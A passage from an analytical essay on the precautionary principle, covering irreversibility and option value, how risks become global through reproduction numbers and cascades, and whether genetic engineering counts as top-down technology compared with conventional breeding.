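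Both IPCC definitions also leave out repair, because they refer only to recovery through natural processes. If a lake would take a thousand years to clear by itself, the damage counts as irreversible under these definitions even if a city could dredge the lake by next summer. This convention is sensible for climate research but misleading for lake management. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* includes both the possibility that effects fade once people stop sustaining them and the possibility that people can reverse them deliberately.

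Choosing a time horizon is partly a moral decision. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. People who call ice loss reversible because glaciers can regrow over geological time are treating the species that die out in the meantime as expendable. Buhr and colleagues think the public should help choose the horizon, and recommend that scientists state whose interest it reflects.

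### Why the way back can be longer

Some changes can be undone but are much harder to undo than to cause. In one such pattern, called hysteresis, a changed system doesn't recover when conditions return to the point at which it tipped. People have to push conditions well past that point to restore it.

Shallow lakes are a standard example. A clear lake that receives fertiliser from nearby farms might, for example, stay clear until phosphorus reaches 100 units. Algae then spread and shade the plants on the bottom, which die. Without plants to hold the mud in place, waves stir it up and even less light gets through. If the farmers bring phosphorus down to 90, the lake stays murky because plants still can't grow in the dark. It might clear only at 40. At any level between 40 and 100, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

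Preventing the change would have been far cheaper than undoing it. If each unit of phosphorus costs £1 million a year to keep out, the farmers could have stayed just below the limit by spending about £1 million, but they must spend £60 million to get the clear lake back. They might then be able to spend less, since the lake would stay clear as phosphorus rose again, as long as it stayed below 100.

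A cautious official could easily miss this danger. If she had let phosphorus rise from 60 to 70 and then lowered it again, the water would have stayed clear, and she might have reported that the lake coped well with pollution. But a small trial that never reaches the threshold can't show what it would take to recover from crossing it. Buhr and colleagues quote Rosier and colleagues (2021), who say that without prior knowledge of a system, people generally can't tell whether it has passed a tipping point unless they reverse the pressure and see what happens.

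A lake's mud can absorb so much phosphorus that it releases 50 units by itself. The water then stays murky even if every farm closes, because phosphorus never falls to 40 units, the level at which the water would clear. Dredging the mud would reverse the harm but controlling farms would not, which is a good reason to name the means of reversal along with the time.

Scientists disagree about whether hysteresis is a kind of irreversibility. In a definition collected by Buhr and colleagues, Lenton (2014) calls a change irreversible if the system doesn't recover when the pressure drops back below the tipping point, even if a larger reduction would restore it. Gordon and colleagues treat hysteresis as a separate type of change and keep "irreversible" for changes from which no return is possible. The murky lake that clears at 40 units has therefore changed irreversibly by Lenton's definition but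 not by Gordon and colleagues' definition. A regulator would do better to ask how far the pressure must fall for the lake to recover than whether the change is called irreversible.

### What an open choice is worth

Sunstein takes the economic argument about flexibility from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers, before anyone knows what either choice will be worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

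A small example shows how the argument works. Developing a site yields 10 in each of two periods, and nobody can undo the development. Preserving the site yields 5 in the first period. In the second it yields either 0 or 24, with equal chances, depending on how much people come to value it. The possible plans are these:

| Plan | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop at once | 10 | 10 | 20 |
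| Preserve in both periods | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Preserve, then develop without learning anything | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Preserve, learn the value, then choose | 5 | 17 | 22 |

If the authorities will learn nothing before their second choice, they should develop the site at once, because developing yields 20 and keeping the site yields an average of 17. If they will learn the site's value in time, they should wait. They will then keep the site if its value is 24, or develop it and receive 10 if its value is 0. These two outcomes average 17, and the 5 from the first period brings the total to 22, which is more than the 20 from developing at once.

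Learning is therefore worth 5 to an authority that has waited, since it raises the total from 17 to 22, but nothing to one that has already developed the site, because it can no longer act on what it learns. Economists call this 5 the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher recommend adjusting the benefits of an irreversible decision for the options it destroys. Here, subtracting 5 from development's 20 leaves 15, which is less than the 17 from preserving the site without learning.

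The authorities in this example want the highest average return and are not averse to risk, yet they still do better by rejecting the plan that looked best at first. This argument for precaution is more modest than the argument from ruin, and it applies to many more decisions because it requires neither a catastrophe nor an infinite loss.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the authorities are likely enough to learn the value in time. If they have a probability q of doing so, waiting is worth 17 + 5q on average, which is more than 20 only when q is above 60%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the broader point that delay gains nothing if the missing information will never arrive. An official who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what she expects to learn and by when.

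The example also covers cases between fully reversible and irreversible. Suppose the authorities can restore a developed site to its full natural value at a cost of c. They could develop at once and restore the site if its value turned out to be 24. This plan yields 27 − c/2 on average, as long as restoring the site is worth the cost.

- If c is below 10, developing at once is better than waiting.
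- If c is between 10 and 14, waiting is better, although an authority that had already developed the site would still pay to restore it when the value was 24.
- If c is above 14, nobody would restore the site even then, because 24 minus the price is less than the 10 from leaving it developed.

If restoration costs 15, it is physically possible but will never happen, so for the people making the decision, the development is as final as an extinction. But there is already a case for waiting once restoration costs 10, when the damage is still worth repairing. A rule that protected only against strictly irreversible acts would therefore apply too late.

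Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied choices like this one, where the authorities either build or don't. When the authorities choose an amount instead, such as how much carbon to emit each year, uncertainty doesn't always favour restraint. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It holds, for instance, if information is worth more when people have more flexibility, as at the site, where the news is worth 5 before development and nothing afterwards. It fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

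### Waiting can be irreversible too

The authorities who wait give up 5 in the first period and never get it back. They may make up a loss of money elsewhere, but they can't make up for a loss of life. The most serious objection to treating irreversibility as a reason for caution is that precaution also causes irreversible losses, and the people who suffer them are often harder to see.

Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, but may have a delayed side effect that would kill 30,000 people. A two-year trial would settle the question. If the chance of the side effect is one in ten, the trial prevents 3,000 deaths on average and leads to 1,800, because there is a nine in ten chance that the drug is safe and 2,000 patients die waiting for it. The trial is then worth holding. If the chance is one in twenty, the trial prevents 1,500 deaths on average and leads to 1,900,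 so it isn't worth holding. All these deaths are irreversible, so classifying them that way doesn't help us choose between holding the trial and releasing the drug immediately.

Sunstein writes that regulators face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", meaning that every available option can carry an irreversible harm. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) gives an example in which the last tigers are about to eat the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. One species will disappear either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course. American courts faced a milder version of this problem. Some used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and halt projects on that basis, but they made an exception where the halt would itself do irreparable harm. For instance, blocking a logging road might stop foresters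 from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread.

The objection applies even to climate policy. Judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early is like buying an option, because greenhouse gases build up in the air and early cuts make it cheaper to slow warming later. But money spent on replacing power stations can't be recovered either, and some economists concluded that uncertainty was a reason to spend less at first. Fisher himself wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether the argument favors early cuts or delay. Sunstein believes the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the losses from preventing it. He reaches that view by comparing their sizes and probabilities, which he would have to do whether or not anyone called them irreversible.

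Even so, delay is usually easier to limit than destruction, which favours caution. Officials can end a delay when they like, and a year's delay usually means losing one year's benefit. When a species is destroyed, the benefit is lost for every later year, and no later decision can limit the loss. Ruin is the extreme case, since it ends later decisions altogether. The difference disappears when the opportunity is temporary. If officials approve a vaccine after the epidemic has passed, it doesn't help the people who caught the disease.

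Waiting also sometimes provides no new information. For example, nobody learns how a new crop performs until someone plants it. A small trial can produce the information sooner and with smaller losses than either a ban or a general release, provided people can end the trial and clean up after it, which may be difficult with living organisms.

Flexibility has disadvantages. Sunstein compares some governments to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would give in to the Sirens. A government that keeps open the option of logging a forest may face timber lobbyists every year, and it might protect the forest better by giving up that option. An option can also remain formally open after it has stopped being practical. American law requires federal agencies to consider "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they act. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer,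 then an appeals judge, reasoned that officials rarely tear down a nearly finished project, so a study that arrives after construction has started will probably change nothing.

Keeping options open may also burden people who gain little from it. Sunstein notes that poor countries stand to benefit most from genetic engineering and can least afford strict limits on emissions. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it makes no sense for today's poorer generations to pay for the problems of richer future ones. That is a fair reason to choose cheap precautions over expensive ones, but a poor reason to destroy something that later generations couldn't buy back with any amount of wealth.

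### Four details that make the label usable

Anyone who calls a harm reversible or irreversible should say what would need restoring, who would restore it, how fast and at what cost.

Reversing a harm may mean restoring a function or restoring a particular thing. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". By that standard, a new wetland that filters as much water as the old one reverses the loss. Pols and Romijn object that people also value some things for their own sake. If Paris lost the Eiffel Tower and built another to the same plans, some people would say that the tower was back and others that it never could be. Both answers are reasonable, but a developer who offers a replacement should say which kind of loss it is meant to reverse.

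The target also needs a baseline, which may be the past or the state that would otherwise have come about. Schwinger and colleagues (2022), quoted by Buhr and colleagues, compared a world that emits too much carbon and later removes the excess with a world that never emitted it. They call an aspect of the Earth system reversible if, after the removal, the two worlds differ in that aspect by no more than natural variation. A climate can pass this test and still be much warmer than today's, so a newspaper that called warming "reversible" on this basis would mislead its readers.

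Stopping an activity is different from undoing its effects, and a technology may allow one without the other. *Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test* calls a technology reversible only if both are possible. It concludes that burying highly radioactive waste deep underground isn't reversible by this standard, despite much recent attention to ways of getting the waste out. With some proposals, such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, stopping might itself cause harm.

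Whether a harm is reversible depends partly on who has to undo it, because people's means differ. Pols and Romijn (2013) call a change irreversible for a given party if three conditions hold: its effects will probably outlast that party's lifetime, the party can't get the means to undo it, and it destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something with no equivalent. Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on farmland. The country may get its land back, but the farmers who worked it won't live to see that. A regulator who considered only the nation would classify the change as long but temporary.

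This definition improves on talk of irreversibility in general, but the lifetime condition gives odd results. A change that lasts fifteen years may be irreversible for a woman of eighty and reversible for her granddaughter, though both lose the same fifteen years. For the largest risks, the party that matters is humanity, and nobody knows how long humanity will last. Naming the party and giving the number of years would be simpler.

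The speed and cost of reversal usually depend on each other. Verbruggen uses "revoking costs", which change with time, to measure how far people can revoke an action. A council can remove a new road cheaply in its first year. After twenty years, there are houses and shops along the road, and the council would have to buy them out to remove it. Anyone who calls a decision reversible should therefore also say how long it will stay reversible.

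Whether a repair is affordable also depends on who is paying. A city can easily afford some repairs that a village cannot, and Pols and Romijn point out that one lasting loss makes the next one harder to reverse, because the village has less left to spend on repairs. Officials also sometimes call damage irreversible when they have decided not to pay to repair it. That decision may be sound, but they should tell the people who live with the damage that it is a decision about money.

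Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest shows that whether a harm is reversible can depend on what has to be restored. If loggers clear the forest, a timber company can replant and cut again at a profit within a working lifetime. A park authority that wants a pleasant wood for walkers may need a century and public money. If it wants thousand-year-old trees, it must wait a thousand years, however much it spends. If a salamander species lived only in that forest, nobody can restore it at any price.

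## When is a risk global rather than local?

If loggers wipe out a salamander species that lived in only one forest, the loss is permanent but local. Other harms spread worldwide but end within a year.

Most failures stay local. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) says that a global catastrophe requires all three of the following: a failure in a critical system, meaning one that people depend on for survival; a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world; and a human failure to prevent or contain it.

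### How harm becomes worldwide

Some harms copy themselves, as a virus does in each person it infects and a computer worm does in each machine. Once either is established, the size of the first release hardly matters.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, although nothing is copied. Taleb and colleagues give the examples of a bankrupt firm whose unpaid debts bankrupt its lenders and a power surge that overloads one relay station and sends a bigger surge to others. A cascade can spread only as far as its network. A blackout can't spread beyond the connected power lines, but bank failures can spread across most of the world's borders because banks lend to each other across them.

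Harm can also travel through something everyone shares, such as the air. Volcanic dust doesn't multiply as it spreads, so its effect depends on how much the volcano releases. Avin and colleagues note that an asteroid strike, a huge eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Routes can combine. For example, ocean currents can carry a virus that infects several species of fish.

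Finally, harm can appear everywhere without spreading, because people everywhere use the same thing. Crop monoculture carries this risk, and so does a popular medicine with a hidden fault. The extent of the harm depends on how many people use the product before anyone notices the problem. Suppose a million people a month start taking a drug whose side effect appears after five years. By the time the first patients fall ill, sixty million people will have taken it. If the side effect appeared after a week, the figure would be about a quarter of a million.

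It isn't clear whether Taleb and colleagues count this last route as systemic. They list several notorious medicines, including thalidomide and Vioxx, and say that most of the risks were local. But they call genetically modified food systemic partly because nearly everyone eats it. These judgements are consistent only if both the share of people exposed and whether the harm spreads matter, and Taleb and colleagues don't say how large the share must be.

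Different routes call for different precautions:

| Route | What mainly decides the reach | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | How many new cases each case causes | Isolation or immunity |
| Cascade | Links between the parts, and their spare capacity | Breaks in the network |
| Shared medium | The total amount released | A cap on the total |
| Same product everywhere | The number of users before the harm appears | Slower release, more variety |

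### Where the boundary is sharp

For harms that copy themselves, one number separates local from global. Epidemiologists call it R, the average number of further cases that each case causes. If R is 0.5, a hundred cases lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and so on until the outbreak ends. Counting the first case, one case leads on average to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R),

as long as R is below 1. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, use this formula for diseases that people catch from animals. Physicists use the same one for neutrons in nuclear fuel that can't sustain a chain reaction by itself.

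| R | Average total from one case |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small changes in R matter far more near the threshold of 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a case to the average outbreak, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 cases.

When R, the average number of people each patient infects, is below 1, every outbreak ends by itself. When R is above 1, the disease can keep growing, but it may still die out early because the first few patients happen to infect nobody. Arinaminpathy and McLean put the chance of early extinction at 1/Rⁿ for an outbreak that starts with n cases. If R is 2, an outbreak that starts with one case has a 50% chance of dying out early, while one that starts with ten cases has about a 0.1% chance.

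Growth stops when too few people are left to infect. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease with an R of 1.1 eventually infects about 18% of the population, and one with an R of 2 infects about 80%. Crossing the threshold makes a worldwide outbreak possible but doesn't mean everyone will catch the disease.

R also depends on the population as well as the virus. Monkeypox, which doctors now call mpox, is related to smallpox, and the smallpox vaccine protects against both. Grant, Nguyen and Breban (2020), in *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox*, estimated how R changed after smallpox vaccination ended in 1980:

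| Population | Share immune | R for mpox |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1980–84 | 85% | 0.32 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2011–12 | 60% | 0.85 |
| Countries with little natural exposure | perhaps 10–25% | 1.10–2.40 |

One central estimate is that each mpox case would infect an average of 2.13 others if nobody were immune. That average rises above 1, enough for an epidemic to grow, when immunity falls below about 53%. Mpox was a local disease in the early 1980s, but it could become global without any change in the virus because people had stopped getting the smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox.

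Two years after Grant and colleagues published this estimate, mpox spread internationally. *Monkeypox* (Banuet-Martinez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 80,000 cases by December 2022 in countries where the disease had not been established. That fits the warning, but lost immunity was probably not the only cause. The virus spread mostly through close sexual contact, and some researchers suspect it had also mutated.

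The threshold is sharp, but officials may not know which side of it they are on. For 2011–12, the estimate is 0.85, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 1.25, which spans the threshold. A virus can also cross the threshold by adapting to people. In one simulation by Arinaminpathy and McLean, a virus had to acquire several mutations before any of them helped it much. It jumped from animals to people 6,173 times before it could spread freely, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks went beyond two cases. A health ministry that had seen only the first 6,000 jumps would have had good reason to classify the disease as local. When each mutation helped a little, there was more warning, because the virus caused larger outbreaks before it could spread freely.

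### Where the boundary is blurred

Many environmental harms have no threshold of this kind. *Two Types of Global Environmental Change* (Turner, Kasperson and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes systemic changes, which operate through major Earth systems, from cumulative changes, which are local changes that add up across the world. *Global Environmental Change* (US National Research Council, 1992) gives rising carbon dioxide as an example of systemic change, because emissions anywhere can directly affect events anywhere else. Its examples of cumulative change include the loss of species as people destroy their habitats. Soil erosion on a farm in Iowa doesn't erode fields in Kenya, but if farms everywhere lose soil, the world can grow less food.

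Wilbanks and Kates, in *Global Change in Local Places*, count a cumulative change as global if it happens nearly everywhere or makes up a significant share of the world total. A change can meet one condition without meeting the other. Tropical moist forests grow in only part of the world, but the National Research Council reports that they are thought to hold more than half of all species. Clearing them would therefore be a global loss by share but not by location. What share counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement.

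The National Research Council also acknowledges that the boundary between systemic and cumulative change "is not sharp", because it depends on how fast a change spreads. Soot that falls within a week is mainly a problem for the region downwind, while a gas that stays in the air for a century mixes through the whole atmosphere. Acid rain is between the two, and in 1992 people still disagreed about whether it was a regional or a global problem.

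Turner and colleagues use "systemic" slightly differently from Taleb and colleagues, who mean a shock that spreads from one part of a system to the next. One car's carbon dioxide mixes through the world's air, so the change is systemic in Turner and colleagues' sense. But the warming from that car is too small to measure. The harm comes from the combined emissions of more than a billion vehicles, along with power stations, farms and many other sources. The barriers Taleb and colleagues recommend to stop a shock from spreading can't prevent this harm, so governments have to limit total emissions.

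Taleb and colleagues argue that small amounts of pollution don't call for the precautionary principle because harm grows faster than the dose. If harm equals the square of the amount released, ten units of one chemical do 100 units of harm, while one unit each of ten unrelated chemicals does only 10 in total. They therefore recommend spreading pollution across many unrelated kinds. This is sensible if each chemical is harmless enough in small amounts, but using ten chemicals also gives ten chances that one is much worse than anyone expected.

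### Nuclear power: local until there is a lot of it?

Taleb and colleagues would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of using nuclear power locally, provided that the analysis is careful and the public can trust it. They accept that a reactor meltdown could do great harm, but argue that scientists have studied the dangers extensively and that local use would cause far less damage than a global disaster. If nuclear power were used "in large quantities", however, they would worry about "an unseen risk" and invoke the precautionary principle. They leave the question of how much is safe to "direct analysis".

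On this view, whether nuclear power poses a local or global risk depends on how widely it is used. This idea is sensible and also applies to many other technologies, but it needs some explanation of what changes as the number of reactors grows.

More nuclear accidents would not by themselves make the risk global. A chain reaction in one power station can't spread to another, so the equivalent of a disease's reproduction number (R) between stations is close to zero. If the world had 400 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that makes 1,000 square kilometres uninhabitable for a century, there would be an accident every 25 years on average and about four abandoned zones at any time. With 4,000 reactors there would be about forty zones, covering roughly the area of Switzerland, or 0.03% of the world's land. That would be a terrible record, and fallout would also harm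 people outside the zones. But ten times as many independent accidents would cause ten times as much local harm, which is still far from ruin.

The risk could become systemic if many reactors failed together, for example because they shared a faulty part or lost outside power in the same continental blackout. One tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. Avin and colleagues describe that accident as local in scope, but they also identify a weakness that could affect a whole industry, which is that the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear power were also responsible for promoting it. A weak regulator that oversees fifty reactors may make the same mistakes at all of them.

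The number of reactors matters less than what they have in common. A large fleet with several designs and independent regulators could be safer for the world than a smaller fleet in which every reactor has the same flaw. However, engineers learn less from each design when they build fewer copies of it. Taleb and colleagues could reply that nobody has run thousands of reactors, so even varied designs may share a weakness that nobody has imagined. This is a good reason to expand slowly, but a government can't use it to decide when to stop expanding.

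A limit on scale is also hard to enforce. Regulators usually approve one reactor at a time, and no single approval turns a small quantity into a large one. Someone would have to keep a total across countries and have the authority to refuse a reactor that was acceptable by itself.

Taleb and colleagues point out that some nuclear waste remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years, which gives unlikely failures a long time to happen. If a repository has a one in a million chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within 200,000 years is about 18%. But buried waste doesn't copy itself, and a leak into groundwater would mainly affect the people and wildlife nearby. A single site is therefore better described as a very long-lasting local risk, though a great many leaking sites might eventually add up to a global one.

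Nuclear technology could more plausibly cause global harm through weapons. Avin and colleagues include nuclear war among their scenarios for a global catastrophe, but Taleb and colleagues don't discuss weapons in their assessment of nuclear energy. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The classification therefore depends on whether "nuclear power" means only the reactor or includes the plants that make its fuel. It also depends on where those plants are. A new reactor that runs on imported fuel may add little to the danger of war, but a country's first enrichment plant could add much more.

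### Antibiotics

Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination from their strict rule because, they say, it carries no systemic risk. They also exempt antibiotics, "provided the scale remains limited to the local", but doctors and farmers exceeded that limit long ago.

Antimicrobial resistance occurs when microbes change and no longer respond to medicines (World Health Organization, *Antimicrobial resistance*). About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023 (WHO, *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that resistance caused more than a million deaths in 2021 and could cause some 39 million between now and 2050 (*Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, 2026). Resistance increased between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the combinations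 of microbe and drug that WHO monitored, according to pharmaphorum (*WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance*).

These figures come from a large but uneven set of data. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections, with 104 countries reporting in 2023. But only 36% of countries say they have a national laboratory equipped to test for resistance in the bacteria and fungi that WHO selected. The one-in-six figure also covers only laboratory-confirmed infections. If doctors mostly send samples from patients whose treatment has failed, resistance will be less common among infections in general.

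An allergic reaction to an antibiotic harms only the patient who took it, but resistant bacteria that survive the treatment can multiply and infect people who never took the drug. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, blames resistance on the indiscriminate use of antibiotics and says that poor access to clean water and sanitation makes the problem worse. Heavy use favours resistant strains, and dirty water helps spread them from person to person.

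Using a technology on a small scale reduces the risk but can't guarantee that the harm stays local. In some hospitals, drug-resistant infections such as MRSA have an R (the average number of people each case infects) below 1, so each chain of infection eventually dies out (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013, *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*). A strain with an R above 1 could start in one clinic and spread around the world. When a harm can copy itself, the scale of the technology's first use matters less than Taleb and colleagues' condition suggests.

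Antibiotic use is no longer local, but the strict rule doesn't require governments to ban antibiotics, because resistance is a global risk but not a risk of ruin. Thirty-nine million deaths by 2050 would be about 1.6 million a year, compared with around 60 million deaths a year from all causes, and humanity survived without antibiotics until the twentieth century. A ban would also immediately leave infections untreated, which is the outcome people fear from resistance.

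Governments can therefore compare costs and benefits in the usual way, and cutting needless prescriptions or providing clean water will often be worthwhile. The difficulty is carrying out these measures. WHO found that 173 countries had developed plans against resistance, but only 22% of countries reported that their plans were funded and fully implemented.

### Does connection show that a risk is global?

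Taleb and colleagues believe that the connections between a system's parts can reveal a systemic risk before anyone has identified the harm. If so, regulators could use those connections to judge new technologies. When the biologist Trevor Charles asked for an example, they cited studies of markets, power grids and infectious disease. They said the mechanisms differ, but in each case harm spreads through connected parts unless a boundary stops it.

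The examples support a weaker claim, because researchers who study these systems already know what is spreading, whether it is unpaid debt, an electrical overload or an infection. They could not have predicted the course of mpox from connections alone. Airlines already linked central Africa to Europe in the early 1980s, but each infected person passed mpox to only 0.32 others on average (R = 0.32), so the average outbreak ended after one or two cases.

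Nearly everything is now connected, so a test based only on connection would class nearly every risk as systemic. The same container ship can carry a crop disease and a faulty toaster, so a regulator couldn't distinguish the two risks by shipping route alone. The disease may spread from field to field after it arrives, whereas a fire in one toaster doesn't cause fires in toasters in other countries.

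The shape of a network can still be informative. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, whose study of disease Taleb and colleagues cite, found that the usual threshold for an infection to persist can vanish in very large networks where a few hubs have enormous numbers of links, so even a weakly infectious agent can persist. This strengthens the case for studying connections, but only for things that can spread from one part of the network to another and multiply there.

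Knowing how connected a system is helps more with ruling out global harm than with establishing it. Taleb and colleagues argue that even if the Loch Ness monster exists, the harm it could do is limited to the lake, so there is no reason to invoke the precautionary principle. Their argument doesn't depend on details such as the monster's diet, but it does assume that the monster can't leave the lake.

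A narrower version of their positive claim is also reasonable. People sometimes know how a thing spreads before they know what it will do. For example, a gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild species. If it works as intended, it may reach wherever that species interbreeds, whether its effects are good or bad. Analysts can then establish its reach before they investigate the harm. But they have to know what is spreading, whether it multiplies or fades as it travels, and which barriers would stop it. If they know only that the world is connected, they have what Hansson calls a mere possibility, which exists even for ordinary technologies such as a toaster.

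## What makes a technology top-down rather than bottom-up?

Taleb and colleagues treat how people developed a technology as evidence of how dangerous it is. Every way of making new things produces errors, and their argument is about what happens to those errors afterward.

A farmer who saves seed from her best plants sometimes saves a bad one. If its offspring sicken, she loses a few rows and plants something else the next year. Varieties that do well spread to her neighbours and then to other districts, so by the time a whole country grows one, it has survived many soils, pests and summers. A company can skip those years by designing a variety for a purpose, testing it at a limited number of sites and selling it to most of a country's farmers within a few seasons.

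Suppose a region has 1,000 farms, and a new crop variety has a hidden fault that destroys the crop in its fifth season there. If one farm plants the variety first and the number of farms growing it doubles each season, 16 farms lose their crop and the other 984 learn to avoid the variety. If every farm had planted it in the first season, all 1,000 would have lost their crop.

But if the fault appeared only in the tenth season, 512 farms would already be growing the variety. Slow spread therefore protects people only from harms that appear before the technology has spread widely.

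Testing a technology before release is an imperfect substitute for letting it spread slowly, because conditions combine in more ways than anyone can test. Ten conditions that may be present or absent, such as drought, frost or a particular weed, can combine in 1,024 ways, and a trial at twenty sites covers at most 2% of them. Taleb and colleagues list eighteen medical interventions with unexpected harms and say that all of them had passed best-practice tests. That is a fair description of Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, but it can't be true of the whole list, which includes lobotomy and "obsessive hygiene".

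Engineers have had the same difficulty outside biology. An attempt to modernise air traffic control by traditional planning cost between $3 billion and $6 billion. Its managers abandoned it without changing any part of the existing system, because they couldn't evaluate the risks of putting the changes into use. The builders of the Internet and Wikipedia instead set common rules, let people add small pieces and kept the pieces that worked. Taleb and colleagues find it ironic that biologists adopted top-down planning just as engineers were moving away from it.

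### Artificial things can be bottom-up

In their reply to Trevor Charles, Taleb and colleagues deny that the argument is a preference for natural things. They contrast "non-recursive engineering" with incremental selection. A process is recursive if its results become the starting point for its next round, as when a breeder plants the seed of this year's survivors. In non-recursive engineering, designers plan the whole change in advance and release it widely before they have had much chance to correct it from real-world experience. By this standard, plant breeding is bottom-up even though people do the selecting, and so is much modern software.

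Taleb and colleagues define a genetically modified organism as one with targeted changes to its genes, made to produce an intended effect. Breeders also want particular effects, but they choose plants by their traits and alter the genes only indirectly. Both processes can produce the same kinds of genetic change, including the movement of a gene from one species to another. Taleb and colleagues distinguish them by whether the resulting organism has come through many rounds of selection and testing.

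This argument is better than one about naturalness, but it makes part of their two-column table misleading. The table puts "human-made" in the same column as "top-down", although an encyclopedia that thousands of volunteers correct every day is both human-made and bottom-up.

It also implies that a technology's classification should change as its history grows. American farmers have planted engineered soybeans since 1996, through many seasons and in many soils. Taleb and colleagues would answer that a change to a whole system needs "a very long history" before the lack of harm counts as evidence of safety. They don't say how long, so nobody can tell when an engineered crop would meet that standard.

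### Where genetic engineering ranks

Charles had asked whether their definition covered older laboratory methods such as mutation breeding, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the few plants that turn out to be useful. The question was awkward, because an expert committee had already compared these methods at the request of three US agencies. In the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004), the committee judged how likely each of twelve methods was to cause unintended genetic effects. Taleb and colleagues give the order in their reply:

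| Rank (1 = least likely) | Method | Genetic engineering? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selecting plants from a uniform population | No |
| 2 | Selecting plants from a varied population | No |
| 3 | Crossing varieties already approved | No |
| 4 | Inserting a close relative's gene with a soil bacterium | Yes |
| 5 | Crossing closely related species | No |
| 6 | Crossing distantly related species | No |
| 7 | Fusing cells from different plants | No |
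| 8 | Using mutations that arise when plants regrow from tissue | No |
| 9 | Shooting in a close relative's gene on tiny particles | Yes |
| 10 | Inserting a distant species' gene with a soil bacterium | Yes |
| 11 | Shooting in a distant species' gene on tiny particles | Yes |
| 12 | Mutation breeding | No |

The list contains four engineered methods and eight others, which makes 32 pairs of one engineered and one other method. The engineered method ranks as more likely to cause unintended effects in 24 of those pairs, compared with the 16 expected if the label carried no information. Knowing that a plant is engineered therefore helps a regulator predict unintended effects, but the prediction is wrong for a quarter of the pairs, including for the most disruptive method.

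The committee based its ranking on judgement, not on a count of accidents, and warned against reading too much into the method. It concluded that hazards don't fit "a simple dichotomy" between engineering and other breeding, and that regulators should look at the final product, especially any new substance in it.

Taleb and colleagues correctly reply that genetic engineering holds three of the four highest ranks. They also object that the committee ranked unintended *genetic* effects, and that the order might differ for effects on whole plants or ecosystems. This objection is fair, because one new working gene can alter how a plant deals with insects, while a thousand changes in nonfunctional DNA may do nothing.

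Their defence of mutation breeding is weaker. They say that it mostly causes scattered single-letter changes, so a mutated plant stays closer to the original than a typical engineered one. They measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. GATTACA and GATTTCA, for example, have a distance of one. But inserting a gene makes the sequence longer, so the measure doesn't directly apply. The National Research Council committee reports in its chapter on breeding that each mutated line has hundreds or thousands of random mutations. These could be a larger or smaller change than one inserted gene, depending on whether one counts the altered places or considers their effects.

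Another reply is that random damage tends to be obvious. A heavily mutated plant usually grows badly, and breeders throw it away before it can harm anyone. But genetic engineers can keep a plant healthy while making a change whose harmful effects are harder to see.

Mutation breeding has a good record. An international database listed more than 2,200 mutant varieties by 2001, and American growers have planted mutant rice, wheat, lettuce and grapefruit. The National Research Council committee found no case of a mutant variety leaving the market because of an unexpected effect. If people would have noticed such effects, this suggests that fewer than about one in 700 varieties had them. But developers rarely test conventional varieties for toxicity, so less obvious faults could have gone unnoticed.

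### Breeders design, and engineers select

Critics object that the labels exaggerate the difference between the two processes. Breeders also work towards a planned result. They crossed wheat with rye to make a new grain, triticale, and they use DNA markers to choose plants before any trait is visible. Some of their crosses combine thousands of genes that have never been together before. When researchers crossed the ordinary potato with a wild relative, the hybrids produced demissidine, a toxin that neither parent makes.

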